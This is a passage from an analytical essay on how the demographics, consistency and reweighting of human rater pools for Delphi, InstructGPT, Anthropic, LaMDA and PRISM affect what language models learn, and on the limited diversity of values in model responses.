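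The Political Compass Test exaggerates some of this instability. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed its secret scoring formula and found that switching one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average. GPT-3.5's economic position moved by 1.7 points, which could reflect big changes on just two statements. OpinionQA weights its 1,498 questions equally, so a few unstable answers can hardly affect the average. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options and tried other prompt formats, the scores changed slightly, but the ranking of models and the groups they matched stayed largely the same.

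*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices as the only practical format for a study with millions of responses. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many political questionnaires. In Röttger and colleagues' rewording test, both models stayed economically left and libertarian throughout. But nearly all these questionnaires force a choice, so agreement between them doesn't show that the lean appears in conversation.

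Open-ended tests have their own problems, since they require judging what opinion a paragraph expresses. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) used a classifier for this and acknowledges that the method can be more subjective than multiple choice.

The objection weakens precise scores more than it weakens findings about which way a model leans. If a new wording can reverse a third of a model's answers, a difference of 0.01 between two groups means little. But text-davinci-003's preference for liberals held up in the checks that Santurkar and colleagues ran. They still consider it an open question whether the same preference would appear in a dialogue.

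## When raters' backgrounds change what a model learns

Raters from different backgrounds can teach a chatbot different things only if they choose different responses and the responses on offer differ in ways that matter to them. The evidence on their choices looks contradictory, because group averages sometimes differ clearly, yet a person's age, race and sex barely help to predict how they will rate a given text. Fewer studies have examined the responses on offer, though these may limit the benefit of a broader pool of raters more than anything about the raters does.

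### The same conversations, rated by everyone

When different people rate different prompts, an apparent difference between groups could come from the prompts they saw. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, taken from the corpus that Google collected for LaMDA, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about whether the chatbot's last reply was harmful, biased, false, politically partisan or against policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe".

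The researchers wanted to compare groups rather than mirror the US population, so they aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by crossing four racial categories with three age bands. They recruited 123 Americans and dropped 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 comprised 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

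That quality check removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, a difference that chance would rarely produce ($p \approx 0.02$ on a chi-squared test). The men may well have been more careless, but a developer who recruits a balanced pool and then filters it for quality can still end up with an unbalanced one.

Raters called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time. Replacing the raters' majority labels with those of Google's in-house safety experts would have changed the label on 34% of the conversations, nearly always from "safe" to "unsafe".

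*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of Black and white raters disagreeing. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) judged the reply unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 white raters (36%). The difference is easy to believe given the history of racial violence in the United States, but it is less convincing as statistical evidence because the researchers picked the example from a large set. Even if Black and white raters never truly differed, up to about seven of the 350 conversations would show a gap this large by chance.

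### Effects that appear only in combination

To look for general patterns, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with two earlier rounds, in which raters in the United States and India had judged another 990 conversations. The three rounds had 252 raters in total. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for how strict each rater was and how dangerous each conversation was, then estimated the additional effect of raters' demographics.

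Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women were about 54% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than white raters to rate one safe. If such effects are real, balancing a pool on race and gender separately isn't enough, because a pool can have the right number of women and of East Asians but hardly any East Asian women.

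The samples behind these findings are small. The combined data include only 24 Asian raters who were not South Asian, so the estimate for East Asian women may depend on about a dozen people. Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a graph caption.

Demographics and the round of data collection together explained 28% of the variation in the ratings. The round made the largest difference, and the rounds differed in their conversations, countries and recruitment, so not all of the 28% can be credited to demographics. Adding interactions between race and the other factors raised the figure to only 30%.

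### Five hundred and fifty raters with similar averages

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any differences between groups. The study used 2,262 dilemmas of the kind people bring to chatbots, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to a worried team. Each dilemma offered two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 said which action was preferable.

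The table shows how often each group chose the action that expressed the trait.

| Trait | US | England | Other countries | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

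These results are reassuring about the groups the researchers recorded, but they don't cover race, religion or politics. Raters in the "US" and "England" categories supplied 93% of the ratings, so the study provides little information about how Americans compare with Filipinos or Bangladeshis.

Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide differences that cancel out. Suppose Americans choose the empathetic action in 60% of dilemmas about work and 40% of dilemmas about family, and the English do the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both nationalities average 50%. A difference like the one over the lynching reply could disappear from an average in the same way.

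The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Homan and colleagues also found no clear overall effect of race or gender. They found differences for particular combinations of traits and on particular conversations, and the averages that Taubenfeld and colleagues published could not show either kind of difference.

### Why group membership predicts individuals poorly

Group averages can differ without each member resembling the average. Social scientists call the assumption that members do resemble it the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would rate online comments for toxicity. One version had a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. Another version shuffled people between groups at random.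 The version with the real groups predicted ratings no better than the one with random groups.

That test made it hard for demographic information to improve the predictions, because the model also learned from each person's own ratings. Those ratings already showed how strict someone was, so their age could add less. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a test without this drawback in *Beyond Demographics*. They gave Llama 3 8B the kind of output layer that reward models use and trained it on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including ratings of the 350 conversations that Aroyo's team studied. Some versions received only the text, and others also received the rater's ID number or their age, gender, race and education.

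Demographics helped the model predict new ratings by people it had already seen, though ID numbers helped much more. For new people, adding demographics barely improved on predictions made from the text alone. The researchers explain this difference by showing that demographics had mainly helped with raters who had unusual combinations of traits. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her rating habits from that description without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

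*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reached a more favourable result, reporting that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by 10% and that adding raters' survey answers raised the improvement to 22%. Detailed profiles may have identified individuals there too, or demographics may matter more for some texts than for others.

Two groups can differ on average even when you can infer little about any one person from their group. Suppose, for example, that groups X and Y are the same size and choose between responses A and B. All figures are invented, and the last row repeats the example from the first section.

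| X choosing A | Y choosing A | Correct guesses without knowing the group | Correct guesses knowing the group | Variation explained by group | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 66% | 66% | 0.7% | A in both |
| 54% | 46% | 50% | 54% | 0.6% | A in X, B in Y |
| 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% | 25% | A in X, B in Y |

If 70% of one group and 62% of the other prefer A, the best guess for anyone is A, so learning a person's group doesn't change the guess. But a survey of 1,000 people from each group would easily detect the difference between them.

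With a 54–46 split, group membership is almost useless for predicting an individual's choice, but it can determine what a model learns. If a developer tunes without a penalty, an all-X pool produces a model that always gives A, and an all-Y pool produces one that always gives B. Studies that fail to predict individuals' choices from demographics therefore don't show that a pool's composition is harmless, though they do show that hiring a few people from a group is an unreliable way to capture its views, since they may be untypical.

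### Inconsistent raters are a separate problem

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't record a preference. They reanalysed scores from two datasets. For PRISM, 1,500 people talked with chatbots and scored the responses from 1 to 100. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

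These were extreme cases, but milder ones were common. When the same person rated two PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether raters' characteristics predicted who rated inconsistently. For each rater and type of harm, they compared the variation in the ratings with the variation in an equally large random sample of that rater's ratings. Race, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion explained little of this measure. Stable differences between raters, whatever their cause, accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation, while differences between types of harm accounted for about half. The PluriHarms analysis had 97 raters, so it can't exclude small demographic effects.

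Demographic groups may still disagree with one another despite this result. A rater is inconsistent when they answer the same question differently on different occasions, whereas groups disagree when their typical answers differ. If each rater in group X gives a prompt ratings that vary around 70, and each rater in group Y gives it ratings that vary just as widely around 40, demographics explain the 30-point gap but none of the inconsistency.

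Inconsistent answers can also make the disagreement between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 80% of group X and 30% of group Y truly prefer A, but one answer in five is a coin toss. The recorded shares are then 74% and 34%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. Hiring more raters who are equally inconsistent makes these figures more precise but doesn't correct the gap.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the result without making the pool noticeably more or less diverse. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't obviously better, because prompts about the same type of harm can differ in seriousness, so a discerning rater may score as inconsistent.

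Working conditions might also shift a rater's answers over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes, without data, that sustained stress could change what raters reward. Averaging across raters wouldn't remove the effect if similar stress pushed most of them the same way. If a vendor gave harsher work to its staff in one country, the resulting difference in ratings could look like a difference in national values.

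### When every response expresses the same values

Even a pool of raters that perfectly matches the world's population can't choose a response that nobody shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can choose the kindest or the clearest of them but can't show that they wanted a religious one.

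The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as one for help with travel plans, and translated them into each country's main languages. Each person saw 20 of the requests, with four responses to each. Two responses took opposite sides on a question of values, one was balanced, and the last was Llama 3.3's default answer.

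Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values versus secular ones, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

People's preferences varied widely within every country and centred on the balanced responses. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests, and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed. In English, almost every answer leaned towards secular and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, the models' range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

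The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person's score was based on about seven choices per contrast, and each model's on about three times as many answers, so chance alone would spread people's scores out more. Chance wouldn't explain why the models' scores lean to one side while people's centre on the middle.

Using several companies' models doesn't solve the problem either. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten models from different families about dilemmas that split people evenly, and on average, more than 83% of the models recommended the same action.

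### Making the options differ

Developers usually generate responses independently, so a model's first answer has no effect on its second. Across the 21 models, a set of four independent responses included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. If every request had the same chance of a traditional response, that chance would be about 4% per response, since $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$. A developer would then need about 22 responses for a 60% chance of getting at least one with traditional values.

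Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by asking a model to write all four together and to make them represent "diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a survival-oriented response also rose, from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such responses but rarely did so by default.

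To test whether this helped models learn, the team compared three sets of responses to PRISM's opening prompts: independent responses from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama. GPT-4o chose the response closest to a given value, such as traditionalism, and the researchers used its choices to steer two Llama models by four methods. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered models expressed the value more strongly than the unsteered models did.

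Models fine-tuned on either set of independent responses, including the set sampled from 21 models, beat the originals only about half the time, as they would by chance. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated responses, which came from a single model asked for variety, won about 70–90% of the comparisons.

No human raters took part in this experiment, and the same artificial judge supplied the training choices and assessed the results. The experiment is still informative about rater pools because the judge behaved like a pool of people who all favour traditional values every time, which is far more skewed than any real pool. Even so, its choices could hardly make a model more traditional when the responses it chose between lacked contrast.

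The same limit would apply to a broader pool. Suppose replacing a pool shifts the vote by 25 points when two responses express different values, and not at all when they express the same ones. The average shift is then less than 4 points if 15% of comparisons contrast different values, and 15 points if 60% do. So a developer could hire raters in dozens of countries and still collect almost the same preference data if few of the comparisons contain such a contrast.

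This is consistent with the small effect of common preference datasets in *Value Drifts*. But the mix of raters could still matter with ordinary responses, which can differ in tone, length or caution. Ali and colleagues found modest differences in toxicity and emotional awareness between models tuned on different groups' ratings. PRISM is also fairly small, and a developer with a million comparisons might find enough contrasting pairs even if they were rare.

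### The Community Alignment dataset

The Meta team used its sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. The first set in each conversation contains three negatively correlated responses and one default answer from Llama. For 44% of comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing.

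The full pool isn't representative of the five countries because its members came from a data-labelling platform. The team therefore selected a subset of 2,215 people, balanced within each country on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region.

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Ten ratings give a rough idea of whether a prompt divides people, but much less information about the groups within the ten. If three of the raters are over 60, the share of them who prefer a given response can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The typical rater contributed 67 comparisons, which should make it easier to separate personal habits from group differences.

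Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset with Anthropic's early preference data, which they list as having 115 annotators. That figure appears to be the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, not the total number of annotators.

### Reweighting a pool to match a population

If a group is scarce in the pool, a developer can count its choices more heavily instead of hiring more raters. The weight for group $g$ is

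$$w_g = \frac{\text{population share}_g}{\text{pool share}_g}$$

which is the reciprocal of the representation ratio. During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the rater's weight.

If the pool is 90% X and 10% Y but the target population is 60% X and 40% Y, each choice by a member of X gets a weight of 0.67 and each choice by a member of Y gets a weight of 4. If 80% of X and 30% of Y choose A, the unweighted vote for A is 75% and the weighted vote is 60%, the same as the target population would give.

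Weighting raters to match a population works less well when a group has few members. To match the US population, a developer would have to count each of the two Hispanic respondents to Anthropic's surveys nearly 14 times. If all 143 respondents had done equal amounts of work, those two people would control 19% of the vote, and the effective number of raters would fall from 143 to 44. Asking them for thousands more comparisons would help only a little, because the added data would still reflect the tastes of the same two people.

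Reweighting can therefore make an estimate worse. Suppose a population is 80% group X and 20% group Y, but the rater pool is 98% X and 2% Y. In the population, 60% of X and 40% of Y prefer A, so 56% of the population prefers A. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error if each rater makes one choice.

| Size of pool | Raters from Y | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
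| 100 | 2 | 6.1 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |

Without weighting, the pool's vote is 3.6 points too high on average, however many people the developer hires. Weighting removes that bias but magnifies the random error from Y's few members. In the pool of 100, the added random error outweighs the benefit. Survey researchers often compromise by capping the largest weights or by moving a small group's estimate part of the way towards the overall average.

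Even the study designed to compare groups of raters had small groups, which made its estimates imprecise. In that study, 16 of 23 Black raters judged the lynching reply unsafe (95% confidence interval 49% to 84%), as did 9 of 25 white raters (20% to 55%). A large pool can also include too few people from some groups. The toxicity study had 5,002 raters, but only 23 were nonbinary, and its accuracy for them varied several times as much between runs as its accuracy for men or women.

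Reweighting also can't make up for a group that is missing from the pool, or correct for traits the developer didn't record. A pool weighted to match the population on race could still be too liberal or too educated. Reweighting also requires linking each rater's demographics to their choices, which the anonymous surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic did not allow.

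## The rater pools side by side

Delphi's critics objected to a pool that was mostly white and American. Anthropic's red-teamers closely fit that description, but the people who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT did not. The table compares these pools with Google's safety labellers for LaMDA and the participants in PRISM, a research dataset for which 1,500 adults rated live chatbot responses in late 2023.

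| Pool | Raters | Answered survey | Country | White | Age | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (Delphi) | 137 | Not stated | 94% had spent 10+ years in the US | 89% | 39% aged 30–39 | 44% bachelor's; higher degrees not given |
| Social Bias Frames (Delphi) | Not given | Not given | Not given | 82% | 36 ± 10 years | Not given |
| Moral Stories (Delphi) | Probably 130 | Not stated | 98.5% located in the US | 76.9% | 35.4% aged 30–39 | 53.1% |
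| InstructGPT | About 40 | 19 | 17% American by nationality | 31.6% | 74% under 35 | 89.5% |
| Anthropic, red-teamers | 324 | 115 | All US-based | 81.7% | 25% under 35 | 64.3% |
| Anthropic, select workers | About 30 | 28 | US; not stated for the Upwork half | 67.9% | 46% under 35 | 71.4% |
| LaMDA, safety labellers | 116 | Not stated | US | 41% | 34% aged 25–34 | 77%, including two-year degrees |
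| PRISM | 1,500 | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Skews white | 18 and over | Skews educated |

The figures for Anthropic's red-teamers come from the 115 of 324 who answered. By the same reasoning as for InstructGPT, the white share of all 324 could be anything from 29% (if every non-respondent was not white) to 94% (if every one was). A figure near the low end is unlikely, since nearly all the red-teamers came from Mechanical Turk, where other projects also found mostly white workers. Anthropic's select workers and PRISM's participants are the only pools in the table known to have answered almost in full.

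### Country

The 98.5% for Moral Stories is the share of people located in the US, while the 17% for InstructGPT is the share of American nationals. The share of InstructGPT's labellers who lived in the US may have been well above 17%, but it almost certainly wasn't close to 98.5%, because Ouyang and colleagues would then have had no reason to mention Southeast Asia.

The next table compares the pools with the world's population, using rounded population shares. It treats nationality and residence as the same, which is accurate enough for ratios of this size.

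| Group and pool | Share of pool | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US, Moral Stories | 98.5% | 4.2% | 23 |
| People in the US, Anthropic's red-teamers | 100% | 4.2% | 24 |
| Americans, InstructGPT respondents | 17% | 4.2% | 4 |
| Filipinos, InstructGPT respondents | 22% | 1.4% | 16 |
| Bangladeshis, InstructGPT respondents | 22% | 2.1% | 10 |
| People in the US, PRISM | At least 20% | 4.2% | At least 5 |

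InstructGPT's respondents were much less American than Delphi's workers, but they were still far from representative of the world's population. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so a random group of 18 would include about six from those two countries. OpenAI's survey had one Indian respondent and none from China.

PRISM's ratio for the US is high by design. Its researchers wanted census-matched samples from the US and the UK, which required at least 300 people in each country. They then set up separate studies in 33 other countries and spread the participant places across world regions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* acknowledges that the two large samples skew the dataset towards Western nations that AI research already over-represents.

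If the reference population is the United States instead, the Moral Stories and Anthropic pools match it almost exactly on residence, while Americans are heavily under-represented among InstructGPT's respondents.

### Ethnicity

For the pools recruited in the US, how the share of white raters compares with the population depends on whether "white" includes Hispanic people. The census figure of 75.8% includes them, and excluding them lowers it to about 59%. The last column uses a Hispanic population share of 19%.

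| Pool | White | Ratio if the census figure includes Hispanic people | Ratio if it excludes them | Ratio for Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 1.17 | 1.51 | Not given |
| Social Bias Frames | 82% | 1.08 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| Moral Stories | 76.9% | 1.01 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Anthropic, red-teamers | 81.7% | 1.08 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Anthropic, select workers | 67.9% | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
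| LaMDA, safety labellers | 41% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

By the broader definition, white people are represented almost exactly in proportion among Moral Stories' workers and are slightly under-represented among Anthropic's select workers. By the narrower definition, they are over-represented in both pools. A developer could therefore use accurate figures to defend either pool, and a critic could use accurate figures to attack it, depending on which definition each chose.

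Moral Stories shows which comparison is fairer, because its table lists people who gave more than one ethnicity. In the results, which Jiang and colleagues reproduce, 1.5% of workers were Hispanic and another 0.8% were Hispanic and white. If the pool had 130 workers, that is three people in total. Hardly any of the white workers can have been Hispanic, so 1.30 is the better ratio, and the pool had too few Hispanic workers despite the apparent match on race. The same is probably true of Anthropic's pools, although some of their Hispanic workers may have chosen "white".

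The similarity between Delphi's and Anthropic's workers is clearer in total variation distance, which here is the share of workers a project would have to replace to match the US population. If that population is 59% white and not Hispanic, 13% Black, 19% Hispanic and 9% everyone else, the distance is 0.24 for Social Bias Frames, 0.24 for Moral Stories and 0.23 for the 143 people who answered Anthropic's two surveys. In each case, most of the replacements would have to be Hispanic. Social Chemistry, the source of most of Delphi's data, is probably further from the population, since white workers alone exceed their share by 30 points.

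Critics are right that these pools are "too white". Black workers' share of Delphi's and Anthropic's pools was between a quarter and two-thirds of their share of the population. Hispanic workers were even more underrepresented in every pool that counted them except LaMDA's, but a developer who hears only "too white" may recruit more Black workers and overlook Hispanic workers.

Most of InstructGPT's respondents were not American, so US categories are a poor basis for comparison. For example, comparing the 10 who chose "Southeast Asian" with the proportion of Asian Americans would give a huge ratio that means very little.

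### Education

Graduates are over-represented in all the pools that reported education. Ganguli and colleagues used a census figure of 32.9% for graduates. The share is 1.6 times that figure in Moral Stories (53%), 2.0 times in Anthropic's pool (66%) and 2.7 times among InstructGPT's respondents (about 90%). Differences in survey wording may explain the gap between Delphi and Anthropic, so the share may not rise as steadily from Delphi to the RLHF pools as it appears to.

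Moral Stories listed two-year associate degrees separately, and its 53% figure leaves them out. Anthropic's workers could choose "high school or some college", "college degree" or "graduate or professional degree", so a worker with an associate degree could reasonably have chosen "college degree". Counting associate degrees raises the Moral Stories figure from 53.1% to 66.2%, almost exactly the same as Anthropic's.

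| Comparison with Moral Stories | Associate degrees not counted in Moral Stories | Associate degrees counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 94 of 143 | 66% against 53% ($p \approx 0.03$) | 66% against 66% (no difference) |
| LaMDA, about 89 of 116 | Not comparable | 77% against 66% ($p \approx 0.07$) |
| InstructGPT, 17 of 19 | 89% against 53% ($p \approx 0.002$) | 89% against 66% ($p \approx 0.06$) |

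These tests treat each group of respondents as a random sample, though none was. Even so, only InstructGPT's respondents were clearly more educated than the Moral Stories workers, and that evidence is weaker if many of the InstructGPT group's "undergraduate degrees" were two-year degrees. If none of the OpenAI contractors who didn't respond had a degree, the share of all 40 with one would be 42.5%, which is below the Moral Stories share.

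Moral Stories also doesn't represent Delphi as a whole well, since it supplied only 8.6% of the training data. Social Chemistry supplied 87%, and according to the published summary, 44% of its workers had a bachelor's degree and 36% had some college or an associate degree. The remaining 20% could have had graduate degrees or no college education, so the share with at least a bachelor's degree was between 44% and 64%, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.9.

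The RLHF pools were probably at least as educated as Delphi's, but the claim that RLHF worsened this skew depends mainly on data from 19 people. The ratio of 2.7 may understate how atypical those 19 are, because degrees are rarer in Bangladesh and the Philippines than in the United States.

### Age

Both Delphi's pools and the RLHF pools had few older people. Just over a fifth of US adults are 65 or over, but only two of the 143 people who answered Anthropic's surveys were that old, and none of the 19 who answered OpenAI's were. Moral Stories reported that 6.2% of its workers were in their sixties and none were older. Even if everyone in that 6.2% were at least 65, the representation ratio would be below 0.3.

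The pools differ more in their share of young adults. Three-quarters of InstructGPT's respondents were under 35, but a quarter of Anthropic's red-teamers were, and none of the red-teamers who answered was under 25. Descriptions of RLHF raters in general as young are probably based on OpenAI's survey.

### From the rater to the model

Two rater pools with the same demographics can affect a model differently, because projects differ in what they ask of raters and how they process the answers.

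| | Delphi | InstructGPT | Anthropic | LaMDA (safety) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's task | Judge an act | Rank four to nine responses | Choose between two responses | Check a response against rules | Score up to four responses from 1 to 100 |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the worker | Written instructions, with helpfulness first | Mostly the worker, except on honesty | 22 written rules | The participant |
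| Screening | Qualification process for Social Chemistry | Agreement with researchers | Quality of writing and conversation | Checks against experts' answers | English speakers; no test of opinions |
| Disagreement | Mostly one worker's judgement | Mostly one rater per prompt | One worker per choice; weakest preferences dropped | Majority of three | Kept, with each rater's ID |
| Next stage | Model learns to repeat the verdict | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Classifier removes responses | None; a developer must choose to use the data |

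Raters' moral views influence Delphi most directly. If workers write that an act is rude, the model learns to call it rude. A chat model's raters choose between two responses without stating such a judgement, and their choice may reflect accuracy, tone or length as much as values. This makes it harder for a particular moral view to influence the model.

A view that does get through may come out stronger, however. InstructGPT's training used a penalty strength of 0.02, which plays the role of $\tau$ in the formula for the tuned model. Suppose raters split 55–45 over two responses, a reward gap of 0.20. If the starting model gives both equally often, the model that best satisfies OpenAI's objective gives the favoured one

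$$e^{0.20/0.02} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

times as often as the other. OpenAI's training cannot have gone nearly that far. Ouyang and colleagues report 256,000 practice responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses per prompt, and they mixed in further training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. But the training was pushing towards near-certainty, even on questions where the raters were almost evenly divided.

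Delphi's training has no stage that deliberately favours the majority label. If 55% of the labels for similar acts are "rude" and 45% are "okay", the best-fitting model assigns those same probabilities. A user who sees only the most likely verdict won't learn that 45% of the labels were "okay".

Bai and colleagues checked whether the scores from Anthropic's reward model predicted workers' choices at the right rate. For example, when the gap between two scores implied that 80% of workers would prefer one response, about 80% should have preferred it. The scores were very accurate when the model had learned only from helpfulness data, and slightly underconfident when it had also learned from the red-teaming data. So the reward model captured this pool's preferences fairly faithfully. As the researchers note, the predictions hold for other people only if Anthropic's workers represent them well.

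The second step, tuning the chat model against the reward model, is less faithful to the raters' preferences. Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a chat model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave the chat model higher scores than the independent one did, so some of the later gains came from quirks of one half of the data. Like OpenAI's test on held-out raters, this test could not detect a preference that most of the pool shared.

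LaMDA's safety labels worked more like a veto, because raters could use the filter to block a view but not to add one that the model hadn't written. Google also used the labels to choose dialogues for further tuning, which was the only way they could influence what the model wrote.

Raters' freedom to use their own judgement matters most where people disagree. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge how far red-teamers had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad, and compared their ratings with the red-teamers' own. Agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no. People evidently had different ideas of what counts as bad, so raters' backgrounds could have had a large effect when they were told to use their own judgement. The result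 doesn't show that demographic groups disagreed, since individuals within each group may have differed just as much.

### Which pools the charge fits

Delphi's critics say that its crowdworkers were mostly white Americans and that the model presents their moral judgements as more general ones. Talat and colleagues also accused Delphi's developers of claiming diversity without evidence.

Anthropic's red-teamers are the closest match to Delphi's crowdworkers on both main claims. They lived in the US, about four in five of those who answered were white, and almost none were Hispanic. Their subject matter was also similar, since the most common types in a sample of their attacks were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. They decided for themselves which response was more harmful. The criticism of Delphi applies almost fully to this part of Anthropic's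 data, which is about a quarter of the comparisons. The main difference is that the red-teamers' choices shaped an assistant that was also learning to be helpful, whereas Delphi only made moral judgements. The complaint about claiming diversity does not apply, because Ganguli and colleagues reported that the pool might not fully represent the US population.

The charge applies only partly to Anthropic's select workers. They were mostly white and at least half were recruited in the US, but they also had conversations about essays, travel and household problems, where shared moral assumptions matter less.

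Thoppilan and colleagues at Google describe LaMDA's safety labellers as a demographically diverse set of crowdworkers, and their figures support this for race within the United States. It is therefore wrong to criticize the labellers as too white, though still fair to criticize both them and the rules they applied as too American. A critic of LaMDA's moral outlook would do better to start with the people who wrote the rules.

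PRISM is harder to judge because it is a dataset, not a finished model. Its participants were much more international than Delphi's workers, but they all spoke English, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* states that they still skew white, Western and educated. Participants were asked to hold six conversations, including two about their values and two about something controversial in their community, so the subject matter overlaps with Delphi's. The charge applies to PRISM in part, but a developer can reweight its raters because every score is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, which isn't possible with Delphi's published tables.

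On the available evidence, the original charge does not apply to InstructGPT. Only three of the 18 contractors who gave a nationality were American. White Americans could still have been a majority of the 40, but only if they made up at least 18 of the 22 whose nationality is unknown. The contractors also judged few moral questions. Critics have better grounds for objecting that OpenAI chose about 40 people, probably most of them graduates, partly because they agreed with its researchers. This objection holds whatever the contractors' nationalities.
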